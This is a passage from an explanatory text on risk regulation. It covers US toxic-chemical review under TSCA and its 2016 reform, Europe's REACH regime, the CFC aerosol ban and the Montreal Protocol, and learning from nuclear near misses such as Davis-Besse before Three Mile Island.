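
1. At least 90 days before commercial production, the company describes the chemical's structure, expected volume, likely exposures and disposal, and supplies any toxicity results it has.
2. One group of scientists rates the chemical's toxicity, partly by comparing its structure with those of better-known chemicals.
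3. Another group rates how much of it is likely to reach people and the environment.
4. If none of these ratings causes concern, the chemical passes.
5. Otherwise it goes through up to three further levels of review by more senior officials, who can demand tests, restrict the chemical or ban it.

Companies submitted 38 notices in 1979 and 1,248 in 1984. By 1985 the EPA had the equivalent of 125 full-time professionals to review them, or about 1.2 months of one person's work per chemical. Much of that effort was wasted, because companies filed early to avoid delays and only about three in ten of the chemicals had gone into commercial production. The EPA saved some time by exempting most large polymers, chemicals made in small amounts, and those that never leave the factory. Morone and Woodhouse considered the exemptions a sensible experiment because reviewers could then concentrate on more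 dangerous substances.

The EPA rejected fewer than 0.4 percent of the chemicals outright. At that rate, it would have rejected at most five of the chemicals submitted in 1984, whereas the official's estimate implied that 125 to 250 were hazardous. Companies may have held back their riskiest chemicals because they expected a refusal, the estimate may have been too high, or the reviewers may have been missing hazards. Outsiders could not easily tell which explanation was right, because about half the notices contained at least one claim of commercial secrecy, and some companies claimed that everything about the chemical was confidential. This secrecy prevented feedback from independent scientists, who might have caught the reviewers' mistakes.

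Morone and Woodhouse wrote that the law made manufacturers demonstrate the safety of new chemicals, but in practice it demanded much less. At a workshop summarized in the National Academies' *Identifying and Reducing Environmental Health Risks of Chemicals in Our Society* (2014), an EPA official explained that a company had to hand over the information it already had but did not have to generate any. The Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, complained that the EPA then treated a lack of evidence of harm as evidence of no harm. Companies that had not tested a chemical therefore had little reason to do so.

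### The testing committee's funnel

For chemicals already in use, the act created an Interagency Testing Committee with members from fourteen federal agencies and programs. The committee recommended which chemicals companies should test first. Its list could never exceed fifty entries, and the EPA had a year to respond to each recommendation. Congress wanted to force action on the most important chemicals without overwhelming the agency.

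The committee began with a computer search of scientific articles on toxicity, which produced a working list of several thousand chemicals. It scored each one on production volume, the amount likely to enter the environment, the number of people exposed, and structural similarity to known hazards. Staff then examined the highest scorers in detail, and the committee chose among about sixty a year using dossiers of ten to fifty pages. It favored chemicals with both high exposure and probable high toxicity.

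| Stage, up to 1986 | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| In commercial use | More than 60,000 |
| Considered by the committee | Nearly 4,000 |
| Reviewed in detail | About 500 |
| Recommended for testing | Just over 100 substances or classes |

Morone and Woodhouse expected about half of the recommendations to lead to earlier or more thorough testing than would otherwise have taken place.

The committee's exposure figures were poor. The only nearly comprehensive source was a 1972 survey of five thousand workplaces. The survey counted everyone at a workplace that used degreasing solvents as exposed to chlorobenzene, for example, because many of these solvents contain it. The EPA later decided that assumptions like this had exaggerated exposure by up to 1,000 percent. The committee had no comparable source for exposure outside work.

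Errors of that size can reverse a ranking. Suppose officials rank chemicals by multiplying a toxicity score by the number of people exposed. Chemical A has a toxicity score of 2 and appears to reach a million people, so it gets 2 million points. Chemical B has a score of 5 and reaches 200,000 people, so it gets 1 million points, and officials test A first. But if the survey overstated exposure to A tenfold, A should have only 200,000 points, and officials should have tested B first.

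The initial search also created a bias against chemicals that nobody had studied. These would not appear in the scientific articles, so they were unlikely to reach the scoring stage, even though they might have needed testing the most.

The committee also tried to save time by recommending whole classes of chemicals. One class, dyes based on benzidine, turned out to include about 500 dyes sold under 25,000 trade names, with very different uses and exposures. The committee went back to recommending mostly individual chemicals.

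Its recommendations achieved little until a court enforced the one-year deadline for responding to them. By mid-1980, the EPA had proposed responses for only four of the thirty-three chemicals past that deadline. The Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued, and the court ordered the agency to produce a plan. The EPA had caught up by late 1983, partly by negotiating voluntary testing with companies instead of requiring it.

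In 1986 Morone and Woodhouse called this effort to set priorities "a genuine breakthrough in government's approach to regulation." They added that it was too early to know whether the results would be significant, and that cancers from recent decades of chemical use might still appear.

### Asbestos, PFAS and the chemicals Congress left alone

The act led to little testing. It allowed about 62,000 chemicals to stay on the market without any review. To order tests on one of them, the EPA first had to show that it might pose an unreasonable risk or that exposure was extensive. Denison, a scientist at EDF, called this a "classic Catch-22," because the agency needed evidence of danger before it could order the tests that would provide it. Denison reported that the EPA required testing for only about 200 chemicals in the law's first 32 years.

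Restricting a chemical was even harder. Few substances had a stronger case against them than asbestos, a mineral fiber that causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. The EPA banned most products containing it in 1989, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, threw out most of the ban in 1991. The act required the agency to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk, and the judges ruled that it had not properly considered milder measures. They also objected to the cost of banning asbestos pipe, shingles and coatings, which they put at $200 million to $300 million to save about seven lives.

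The cost argument had some merit for those products, since the money could probably have saved more lives elsewhere. But the ruling also discouraged the EPA from using its main power against any existing chemical. The EPA had to analyze every milder alternative, so it needed far more evidence to restrict a chemical than a company needed to keep selling it.

PFAS show what happens when nobody tests an existing chemical early. These thousands of manufactured substances make pans nonstick and fabrics stain-resistant, and are called "forever chemicals" because they break down so slowly. Legal Planet's *Everywhere and Forever All at Once* (2024) explains that PFAS were already on the market in 1976, so the law presumed them safe and required no tests. Research now suggests that some of them harm health, and they have spread too widely to recall.

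Even detecting PFAS is difficult. *The EPA's Fiscal Year 2026 Top Management Challenges* (EPA Office of Inspector General, 2026) cited a 2022 government finding that available methods could measure only about 50 of the thousands of PFAS. Regulators have since relied on measures that take effect after contamination. In 2024 the EPA limited certain PFAS in drinking water. In August 2026 another appeals court upheld the EPA's decision to list two PFAS as hazardous substances, which makes polluters liable for cleanup costs (Borst, 2026, *DC Circuit upholds EPA 'forever chemicals' Superfund rule*).

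The government still lacks basic information about who made PFAS and how much they made. The EPA issued a rule in 2023 requiring companies to report this information. According to Beveridge & Diamond's *TSCA Mid-Year Update* (2026), the agency has postponed the start of reporting to as late as January 31, 2027, more than fifty years after Congress passed the Toxic Substances Control Act.

### The 2016 reform

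Congress rewrote the law in 2016, removing the "least burdensome" requirement and letting the EPA order tests without a full rulemaking. The agency must also now work through existing chemicals. It designates some as high priorities and has about three years to evaluate the risks of each. If a chemical poses an unreasonable risk, the EPA must issue a final restriction within two years of the evaluation. The EPA must also make an explicit decision on every notice of a new chemical, which the inspector general's office estimates increased its new-chemical workload about fivefold.

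EPA's *Ongoing and Completed Chemical Risk Evaluations under TSCA* gives the state of the program on October 22, 2026.

| Furthest stage of evaluation | Number of chemicals |
|---|---|
| Final evaluation | 22 |
| Draft evaluation | 10 |
| Earlier stages | 6 |
| **Total** | **38** |

The EPA had issued final restrictions for only five of the 22 chemicals with final evaluations. The act covers more than 70,000 existing chemicals. Most of them probably don't need a full evaluation, but if even 1 percent did, evaluating them would take more than 300 years at the pace of the first decade.

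The restrictions may also not last. In September 2026 the Fifth Circuit struck down the rule on the solvent methylene chloride and the EPA's finding that the chemical posed an unreasonable risk. The rule had prohibited 40 of the chemical's 53 uses (Jones 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The EPA plans to amend two of the other four restrictions, those on perchloroethylene and carbon tetrachloride, and is reconsidering parts of a third, on trichloroethylene.

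The remaining one covers asbestos. In 2024 the EPA banned the remaining uses of chrysotile, the type American companies still used, and both industry and health groups challenged the rule. In November 2026 the Fifth Circuit dismissed all the challenges in *Texas Chemistry Council v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Engelhardt, 2026). It held that no challenger had standing, meaning the kind of injury that would entitle them to sue, so it did not decide whether the ban was justified. *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands* (Gelman, 2026) called it the first asbestos ban under the act to outlast an appeal. The ban took effect 35 years after the first attempt and does not cover asbestos already in buildings.

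### What a priority list needs

The record since 1976 suggests that choosing the right chemicals to test is only a small part of the job. A priority list also depends on data, deadlines, staff and the power to act, and the American program has lacked each at some point.

Data were scarce from the start, and the EPA has not often used its new power to get more. By mid-2026 it had issued no test orders since October 2024. Bergeson and Hutton (2026) noted in *EPA OIG Will Evaluate TSCA Priority Testing List* that the testing committee is supposed to update its priority list every six months, but that its latest published report dates from April 2021. In August 2026 Bergstrand (2026) announced in *Notification* that the EPA's inspector general would investigate whether the committee is still updating the list and whether the agency is acting on it.

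Deadlines have sped up the EPA's work mainly when someone enforced them. The agency named five high-priority chemicals in December 2024 and should have settled the scope of each evaluation within six months. By October 2026 it had published a draft scope for only one. It moved faster on ten older evaluations, which a legal settlement requires it to finish by December 31, 2026. By late October it had published drafts of nine of these but completed none.

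Congress added to the workload without ensuring that there were enough staff to do it. The inspector general's office reported that staffing in the chemicals program had not kept pace with its new duties, and that a staff shortage had delayed reviews of new chemicals. In July 2025 the EPA announced that its total workforce had shrunk by nearly 23 percent, to 12,448. The agency's authority to charge companies fees for this work was due to expire in September 2026, but Congress extended it that month, according to *Continuing Resolution Extends EPA's TSCA Fee Authority* (Bergeson, 2026).

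The EPA's power to act depends on the evidence that courts require. In *The East Fork Decision*, Bergeson (2026) explains that the judges in the methylene chloride case held the EPA to "substantial evidence," a stricter standard than most agencies face, and found its risk assessment inadequate. The same standard can also count against a decision not to regulate. In May 2026 another appeals court sent back a rule on the flame retardant decaBDE because the EPA lacked substantial evidence for leaving some sources of exposure unregulated.

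A weakness at any of these points can cancel out good work at the others. Suppose a listed chemical has a 50% chance of passing each of four steps: getting adequate data, getting a decision on time, having enough staff assigned to it, and having its restriction upheld in court. If these chances are independent, only 1 chemical in 16 ends up with a timely restriction that lasts. Making any one step certain would double that fraction. A better ranking would improve the choice of chemicals but would not change the fraction.

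### Making companies supply the data

The European Union went further than the United States in shifting the burden of proof. Its REACH regulation, in force since 2007, requires companies to collect safety information about the chemicals they make or import and submit it to a central database (Ranger 2026, *EU REACH regulation*). In general, a company that makes or imports at least a tonne of a substance a year may not sell it without registering it. The EU set priorities through its deadlines. Companies had to register the existing chemicals they sold in the largest volumes, and some of the most hazardous ones, by 2010, but had until 2018 for those sold in small amounts.

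This avoids the Catch-22 because officials can ask for data on a chemical without already suspecting it. They still have to check what companies submit and catch companies that submit nothing. The Council of the European Union's *REACH Regulation* (2026) describes 2,603 recent checks by inspectors in 29 countries. One in three substances in imported mixtures lacked the required registration, and 16 percent of the restricted substances inspected broke the rules.

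The European Commission promised in 2020 to fix such gaps, including poor registration files. Its internal review board rejected a first proposal in September 2025, and on April 27, 2026, the environment commissioner told members of the European Parliament that the full revision of REACH would not go ahead, according to the National Law Review's *Commission Officially Sets Aside Plans for a Full Revision of REACH* (2026). The commissioner argued that companies needed legal certainty. The Commission instead plans to update technical requirements through committees of national officials and tighten enforcement against imports.

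Even so, Europe has restricted chemicals faster than the United States. The EU Chemicals Platform's *European Commission unveils revised REACH restrictions roadmap, showcasing progress and new entries* (2026) reports 11 restrictions adopted since 2022 and six more in the final stages. These totals are not directly comparable with the American ones, since one restriction may cover a single use or a large group of substances. But they suggest that requiring companies to supply data helps regulators most when regulators also have a working procedure for using it.

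### The industry's case about cost and delay

Chemical companies argue that the American system exaggerates risks. The Pinpoint Policy Institute quotes Kimberly Wise White of the American Chemistry Council, an industry association, as calling it a "speculative, opaque system" that had found an unreasonable risk in every chemical it evaluated. The EPA chose most of those chemicals because they looked dangerous, so that result is weak evidence of bias. Another witness at the same hearing argued more convincingly that the agency sometimes used assumptions about exposure when it had measurements. The chlorobenzene estimates show how far off such assumptions can be, and the methylene chloride ruling shows that they can also cause the EPA to lose a case.

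Companies are often best placed to supply the missing measurements, but they have little reason to find out whether a chemical is harmful if they can skip testing and then defeat a restriction for lack of evidence. REACH removes much of the advantage of not testing by requiring companies to provide information before they can sell a chemical.

The complaint about delay is stronger. The EPA is supposed to review a new chemical within 90 days, but Beveridge & Diamond counted 571 submissions waiting in its backlog on June 1, 2026. Meanwhile, companies can keep selling older chemicals that nobody has evaluated. In 1980 one manufacturer abandoned six new plasticizers, chemicals that make plastic flexible, after the EPA delayed production and demanded more data. Some industry toxicologists doubted that the new plasticizers were any more dangerous than those already on the market. The EPA did not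 finish evaluating seven common phthalates, which are plasticizers of the older kind, until 2024 and 2025.

Strict rules for new chemicals can make people less safe by keeping more dangerous products in use, much as the Delaney Clause did with pesticides. The EPA could reduce this problem by comparing each new chemical with the one it would replace and quickly approving those that are clearly safer. This comparison would require reliable data on the older chemical too, so faster approval of new chemicals depends partly on testing the old ones.

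Regulators can require a few cheap tests of every chemical that companies sell in quantity, and reserve long, expensive animal studies for chemicals that produce warning signs or reach many people. The cheap tests would miss some hazards, but unlike the testing committee's search of published articles, they would produce at least some evidence about chemicals that nobody had thought to study.

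## Acting early and tightening later against ozone depletion

Cheap toxicity tests would not have revealed the danger of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the most widely used fluorocarbons, because these gases are nontoxic. They also do not burn and react with almost nothing. Manufacturers had used them in refrigerators since the 1930s, in place of dangerous gases such as ammonia, and in aerosol sprays since the Second World War. But because CFCs are so stable, they last long enough to reach the ozone layer. Nobody can contain a gas once it has spread through the atmosphere, so regulators had to decide whether to act on a theory.

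### A theory that chemists could test in parts

Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California, published the theory in 1974. Morone and Woodhouse divide it into five steps:

1. Winds carry CFCs up to the stratosphere, which can take ten years.
2. Ultraviolet light breaks the molecules apart and releases chlorine.
3. The chlorine turns ozone into ordinary oxygen, which absorbs less ultraviolet light.
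4. Further reactions free the chlorine to attack again, so a single atom can destroy tens of thousands of ozone molecules.
5. More ultraviolet light reaches the ground, where it causes skin cancer and may harm crops and animals.

Two reactions account for most of the damage in the upper stratosphere:

Cl + O₃ → ClO + O₂

ClO + O → Cl + O₂

The chlorine atom (Cl) that starts the first reaction is free again after the second. Together the reactions turn one ozone molecule (O₃) and one oxygen atom into two ordinary oxygen molecules.

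Scientists tested the theory's steps separately because a decline in ozone would be hard to detect. Ozone levels can vary by as much as 25 percent from day to day, and they also change with season and location. Most scientists thought they could not confirm the theory by measuring ozone levels until about 5 percent of the ozone had gone.

Arthur Schmeltekopf, a physicist at the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), reported on air samples that weather balloons had collected at heights of up to 17.4 miles. CFCs were reaching the stratosphere in the predicted amounts. They thinned out above about 9 miles, and only traces remained at the top, so something there was destroying them. In laboratories, chemists shone ultraviolet lamps on CFCs and found that each molecule released one or two chlorine atoms.

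Scientists at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in California looked for signs of the next step by measuring hydrochloric acid, which some of the freed chlorine should form. They used balloons and U-2 aircraft and found more of the acid in the upper stratosphere than lower down, which meant it was forming there and not rising from the ground.

Within about a year, even the industry accepted that CFCs reached the stratosphere and broke down there, but the tests did not show how much ozone would be lost.

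### Banning the spray cans first

CFC manufacturers wanted the government to wait for proof. American sales of CFC products were worth $400 million to $450 million a year, and an industry spokesperson called for "a better test in nature before demolishing a major industry." The American Chemical Society complained that no previous regulation had been based entirely on an unverified prediction.

The manufacturers were right that nobody knew the size of the effect, but testing for it in the atmosphere meant waiting until about 5 percent of the ozone was lost. Molina and Rowland expected each 1 percent loss to cause 2 percent more skin cancer, so by then the world would already have been heading for about 10 percent more. Ozone would have kept declining after that, because CFCs can last for a century and those already released would still have been drifting upward.

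In 1977 Congress told the EPA to restrict CFC aerosols if they could "reasonably be anticipated" to endanger public health or welfare, without requiring proof that they did. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, recommended a delay for further study, but the EPA banned most aerosol uses in 1978. It exempted a few products without good substitutes, such as some medical sprays, and did not restrict CFCs in refrigerators and air conditioners.

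Morone and Woodhouse thought the ban allowed more time for research at an acceptable cost. Companies could replace the propellant in spray cans fairly easily, and many had begun to do so before the ban. American aerosols also made up a large share of world CFC production, so the United States could noticeably reduce the danger by acting alone.

The EPA did not use the time well. In 1980 it proposed to limit total American production and auction the right to produce within the limit. It received some two thousand formal complaints, many from a coalition of about five hundred corporations. In March 1982 it announced it would soon propose a limit, but it never did. Sweden, Canada, Norway and Denmark also banned CFC aerosols, but most European countries did not. By 1986 the world was again releasing as much ozone-depleting gas as at the height of the controversy, so the ban had gained roughly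 a decade.

### Reassuring estimates, then a hole

The EPA failed to act partly because the danger seemed to be shrinking. The first three estimates below come from the National Research Council and the last from scientists at Harvard.

| Year of estimate | Expected eventual loss of ozone |
|---|---|
| 1979 | About 16.5 percent |
| 1982 | 6 to 12 percent |
| 1983 | 2 to 4 percent |
| 1985 | About 15 percent, if use kept growing |

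The estimates fell partly because scientists had found processes that offset the damage. Exhaust from aircraft flying below about ten miles helps create ozone, for example, and greenhouse gases cool the stratosphere, which slows ozone destruction. By 1984 the computer models covered about two hundred chemical reactions, more than twice as many as in 1974, and matched measurements much better.

The estimates also depended on how much CFC the world would produce, which chemists had no special ability to predict. The 1979 figure assumed constant production. If production grew by 7 percent a year until 2000, the same panel expected a loss of at least 30 percent. Morone and Woodhouse criticized the council for not giving separate results for low, medium and high growth, since whether to limit growth was the main decision officials faced. The Harvard scientists added that ozone loss might speed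 up sharply once chlorine passed a certain level.

Morone and Woodhouse still wrote in 1986 that the damage "may be somewhat less than originally expected." They also thought international action was unlikely, because any country that restricted CFCs alone would bear the cost while others shared the benefit.

Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey had already published the evidence that would overturn this picture. In May 1985 they reported that October ozone levels over their station at Halley Bay, measured during the Antarctic spring, had fallen by roughly a third since the 1960s. A NASA satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software flagged such low readings as possible errors, and NASA scientists were still checking them when the British paper appeared.

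None of the models had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole, because they covered reactions between gases but not reactions on the surfaces of cloud particles. In winter a ring of wind called the polar vortex traps air over Antarctica, and the air becomes cold enough for clouds to form in the stratosphere. Much of the chlorine there is bound in compounds that do not attack ozone, including the hydrochloric acid that had helped confirm the theory. On the cloud particles these compounds react with each other and release chlorine in a form that sunlight can activate. When the sun returns in spring, the chlorine destroys ozone within weeks. *Towards defining an environmental investment universe within planetary boundaries* describes the hole as a textbook example of crossing an environmental threshold suddenly and unexpectedly.

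Scientists had made a similar mistake with supersonic aircraft. A study sponsored by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted that the exhaust would have an insignificant effect on ozone. In 1971 the chemist Harold Johnston calculated that nitrogen oxides from five hundred aircraft could destroy up to half the ozone layer. Other atmospheric chemists had only recently begun to understand how much these gases affected ozone.

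As with reactor risk assessments, the range of 2 to 4 percent did not allow for anything the analysts had overlooked. It was a weak reason to stop preparing for stricter controls, especially as the effects of a mistake would last for decades. But ignoring models would have been worse, because the 1974 warning was itself a theoretical prediction. The British team found the hole because the survey had kept measuring ozone at the same place since the 1950s, long before anyone expected a problem there.

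### A treaty that governments could tighten

Governments had agreed in early 1985, before the British paper appeared, to cooperate on ozone research and to consider international controls. They adopted the Montreal Protocol on September 16, 1987. Scientists were still working out what caused the hole, and an expedition was flying instruments into it that month. The first limits were therefore another partial precaution. Industrialized countries would freeze production and use of the main CFCs at 1986 levels, then halve both by the end of the 1990s. They would also freeze production and use of halons, bromine compounds used in fire extinguishers. Developing countries that used little of these chemicals got ten extra years to comply.

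Halving emissions of a long-lived gas does not stop it from accumulating. Suppose, with invented numbers, that factories have released 1 unit a year for 20 years, and that the gas lasts 100 years on average. The amount in the air is then:

100 × (1 − e^(−20/100)) ≈ 18 units

Natural processes remove about a hundredth of the amount in the air each year, or 0.18 units. If factories halve their emissions to 0.5 units, the amount in the air keeps rising. They would have to cut emissions by 82 percent to hold it steady. Even if factories stopped emitting completely, the amount would take 69 years to fall by half.

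The negotiators could accept weak limits in 1987 partly because the treaty made it fairly easy to strengthen them. It provides for three kinds of action:

- **Assessment.** At least every four years, the parties must review the limits in the light of current scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. Panels of experts prepare the evidence. According to WMO's *Ozone Assessment Panel Meeting*, the leaders of the scientific panel also bring important new issues to the parties' meetings. (WMO is the World Meteorological Organization, a United Nations agency.)
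- **Adjustment.** The parties can tighten the limits on any chemical already in the treaty. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the developing and the industrialized countries. The decision normally binds every party six months after official notice, with no need for national parliaments to ratify it.
- **Amendment.** To add a new chemical, the parties must amend the treaty, and the amendment binds only countries that ratify it.

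They soon made use of these powers. The dates in the table are those for industrialized countries.

| Year | Main change |
|---|---|
| 1990 | End CFCs and halons by 2000, and add methyl chloroform and carbon tetrachloride |
| 1992 | End halons by 1994 and CFCs by 1996, and add the pesticide methyl bromide and the transitional substitutes called HCFCs |
| 1997 | End most uses of methyl bromide by 2005, and require licenses for trade in controlled chemicals |
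| 2007 | End most uses of HCFCs by 2020, ten years earlier than planned |
| 2016 | Phase down hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs) |

The 2016 change, the Kigali Amendment, dealt with a problem that the treaty had helped to create. Companies had replaced CFCs and HCFCs with HFCs because they do not destroy ozone, but HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases. Their use was growing by 10 to 15 percent a year in 2016, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). Countries agreed to cut production and use by 80 to 85 percent, with deadlines between 2036 and 2047. By October 2026, 175 of the treaty's 198 parties had ratified the amendment. World production and use peaked in 2023 and fell the next year. The Secretariat expects the amendment to avoid up to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

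### What the controls prevented

In 2009 Paul Newman of NASA and colleagues published a simulation of the "world avoided," in which countries never regulated CFCs and use of ozone-depleting chemicals grew by 3 percent a year. The simulated world had lost 17 percent of its ozone by 2020 and 67 percent by 2065, compared with 1980. By 2065, sunburn-causing radiation at northern middle latitudes in summer had more than doubled.

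The projected loss of two-thirds of the ozone layer overstates the treaty's effect, because governments would hardly have let that happen without acting. It is a better measure of how dangerous the chemicals are. Even if countries had acted eventually, delay would have been harmful because the gases last so long.

The ozone layer is recovering slowly. The last full international assessment, from 2022, projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere if countries kept to current policies. Since about 2000, ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have declined by roughly a third relative to their levels before the ozone hole, according to WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. The next full report is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment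 of Ozone Depletion*.

The size of the hole in a single year reveals little about the trend, so anyone who judged the treaty by 2025 or 2026 alone could have reached the wrong conclusion. WMO (2026) ranked the 2025 hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. The 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring, with an average area of 9.6 million square miles. NOAA (2026) attributed its size to an unusually powerful polar vortex. Newman estimated that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had still been at their peak. *Potential drivers of the recent large Antarctic ozone holes* explains that wildfire smoke, volcanic eruptions and the solar cycle also affect the hole.

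### Catching violations and mistaken assumptions

Measurements of the chemicals give quicker feedback. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of NOAA and colleagues reported that emissions of CFC-11, a gas used to make insulating foam, had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. The following year, researchers used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 percent of the increase to eastern China, but monitoring stations elsewhere were too sparse for them to locate the rest. Emissions then fell sharply.

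The discovery probably came early enough to prevent serious harm. *Delay in recovery of the Antarctic ozone hole from unexpected CFC-11 emissions* found that the extra gas had barely affected ozone so far. But foam traps CFC-11 and releases it slowly, so producers might have made about six times as much as the increase in emissions suggested. If they had, and had taken another ten years to stop, the ozone hole's simulated recovery would have come about two years later.

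A legal exemption may cause a longer delay. The treaty does not limit ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as raw materials for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues explain in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer* (2026) that the negotiators assumed only 0.5 percent of these feedstocks would escape; the true amount is larger. Scientific Frontline's *Industrial chemicals delay recovery of the ozone layer* (2026) reports that the emissions could delay full recovery by about seven years. The parties could respond by narrowing the exemption or requiring factories to control leaks. Violations are harder to deal with because the rules already prohibit them.

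The measurements that exposed both problems are at risk. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track long-term recovery is disappearing. A formal procedure for revising limits is much less useful if nobody can tell when a limit has failed. When the parties met in November 2026, they discussed new monitoring stations, particularly in the global South, but could not agree on arrangements for the countries that would host them. They also discussed HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas whose measured emissions do not match what countries report. According to the Ozone Secretariat, they encouraged countries to share their data and asked the scientific panel for more analysis.

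### Why countries kept tightening the limits

Scholars usually mention several conditions that helped, but they disagree about which mattered most.

A few large companies made most of the world's CFCs, so governments had few producers to regulate. DuPont, the largest, had mostly stopped looking for substitutes in the early 1980s, when new rules seemed unlikely. It resumed the work as controls became more likely and announced in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs. The legal scholar Edward Parson gives much of the credit to the treaty's technology panels, in which industry experts worked out how quickly each use of CFCs could end. In this account, substitutes resulted partly from regulation. The timing supports this for refrigerants, since manufacturers had told the EPA around 1980 that they had no economical alternative. The account does not explain the aerosol ban, because substitutes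 for most sprays were already available.

The economist Scott Barrett puts more weight on the treaty's restrictions on trade in controlled chemicals with countries that have not joined. A country that stayed out risked losing both suppliers and customers. This reduced the advantage of letting others bear the cost, the obstacle that had made Morone and Woodhouse pessimistic. The effect of the restrictions is hard to evaluate from the record, though, because they are never imposed if the threat of them persuades every country to join.

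China and India had objected to paying for a problem that richer countries had caused. In 1990 the parties created a fund to help poorer countries switch to other chemicals, and both countries joined the treaty over the next two years. In November 2026 the parties agreed to provide the fund with $695 million for 2027 to 2029.

Others emphasize what governments knew and wanted. The political scientist Peter Haas credited a network of scientists and officials who shared an understanding of the problem and pressed their governments to act. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein pointed out that American officials expected the treaty's benefits to the United States alone to far exceed the costs, largely because it would prevent skin cancers. That helps explain American support, but not why countries that expected smaller benefits also joined.

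These conditions arose together in a single treaty, so nobody can measure their separate effects with much confidence. Nitrous oxide, which the Montreal Protocol still does not control, offers some further evidence about substitutes. It now does more damage to ozone than any other gas people are still emitting. Nitrogen fertilizers release it, and farmers have no simple replacement for them. Morone and Woodhouse reported in 1986 that these fertilizers might threaten ozone as much as CFCs did, and that they had stronger political support because they were more central to the economy.

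## Organising to learn from accidents and near misses

British scientists found the ozone hole because they had kept measuring ozone at the same station for decades. Morone and Woodhouse called learning from experience the least developed of their five strategies because most of the regulators they studied had no such routine for noticing errors.

Near misses are especially useful for learning because they often begin the same way as accidents and leave people alive to explain what went wrong. They are also far more common, as with reactor valves, which stick somewhere every year but rarely cause a meltdown.

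A near miss makes an industry safer only if people detect it, report it, pick it out from less important reports, diagnose the cause, spread the lesson and correct the fault. In its 1979 report, the presidential commission on Three Mile Island found failures at each of these steps.

| Step | What went wrong before Three Mile Island |
|---|---|
| Detect | The pipe behind the relief valve had been too hot for weeks, so another high reading there did not stand out |
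| Report | Owners and manufacturers had a financial reason to keep quiet, because reporting a problem could lead to stricter rules |
| Sift | Analysts without nuclear training screened the reports that arrived from other plants |
| Diagnose | The NRC listed a similar incident as a "valve malfunction" and left out what the operators had done |
| Spread | The manufacturer did not tell its customers that relief valves had stuck open nine times at its plants |
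| Correct | After the valve stuck open in 1978, the owner added a light that showed only that a signal to close had gone out |

### The warning from Davis-Besse

The similar incident took place on September 24, 1977, at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, which had the same make of reactor as Three Mile Island. A relief valve stuck open. The water-level reading rose even though the reactor was losing water, and the operators cut off the emergency cooling. They discovered the open valve after about twenty minutes. The reactor was running at only 9 percent of full power, and the core was not damaged.

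Several people saw what this could mean at a plant running at full power. Two engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, urged their managers to give operators clearer instructions about when to stop the emergency pumps. The second warning came thirteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, and the commission concluded that heeding it could have prevented the accident. Carl Michelson, an engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, had independently reached similar conclusions. The manufacturer took nine months to answer his report and never told its other customers about it.

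The NRC did no better. One of its branches wrote a note in January 1978 asking for better operator instructions, but only at future plants. An inspector named James Creswell spent about five months trying to interest his superiors in the Davis-Besse operators' mistake, then went directly to two commissioners, who met with him a week before the accident.

An inquiry that the lawyer Mitchell Rogovin led for the NRC found that these failures all happened because the industry and the agency had judged incidents almost entirely by how the equipment performed, with little interest in what the operators saw or did. On that view, the problem at Davis-Besse was one bad valve. The inquiry also described a 1974 incident at Beznau, in Switzerland, where a valve stuck open and the water-level reading rose in the same misleading way. The Swiss operators closed off the valve within about three minutes.

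The NRC received thousands of reports a year, which made the problem worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 3 reports out of 3,000 are serious warnings. A reviewer who recognizes 90 percent of the serious ones and wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest will flag about 153 reports, of which about 150 are false alarms. Comparing reports helps more than reading each one more carefully, because nine stuck valves are much more striking than one. In 1978 the General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticized the NRC for having no systematic way to compare reports, and the NRC still had none when the accident happened.

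### The industry's institute

Nuclear utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. David, Maude-Griffin and Rothwell report that every American utility running or building a reactor had joined by the end of 1980, and that the institute had more than 400 employees by 1985. It collects and circulates reports of problems, inspects plants, accredits training programs and helps owners fix recurring faults. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees explained that competing companies cooperated so closely because another serious accident at any plant could have threatened all of them.

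Morone and Woodhouse considered the institute a significant advance. Unplanned shutdowns at American reactors became much rarer over the next two decades, but the NRC was also tightening its rules, so the institute does not deserve all the credit. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear (Information) Power* criticizes the institute for keeping its reports secret. Secrecy probably encourages plant owners to be frank with one another, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the owners act on what they learn.

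Davis-Besse itself provided the worst counterexample. In 2002, when the institute was more than twenty years old, workers at the plant found that leaking acid had eaten through the thick steel of the reactor vessel's lid, leaving only a thin lining to hold back the cooling water. The antinuclear group NIRS, citing a government audit, said that the owner had ignored multiple warning signs and that the lid might have lasted only two more months.

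### Why companies keep quiet and lessons fail to travel

Morone and Woodhouse blamed part of the problem on the hostility between the industry and its critics. Many people in the industry believed that if they proposed a safer design, opponents would cite it as proof that existing reactors were unsafe, and regulators would then order expensive changes to all of them. The commission found that companies were also reluctant to report problems because nobody knew whether the owner or the manufacturer would have to pay to fix them.

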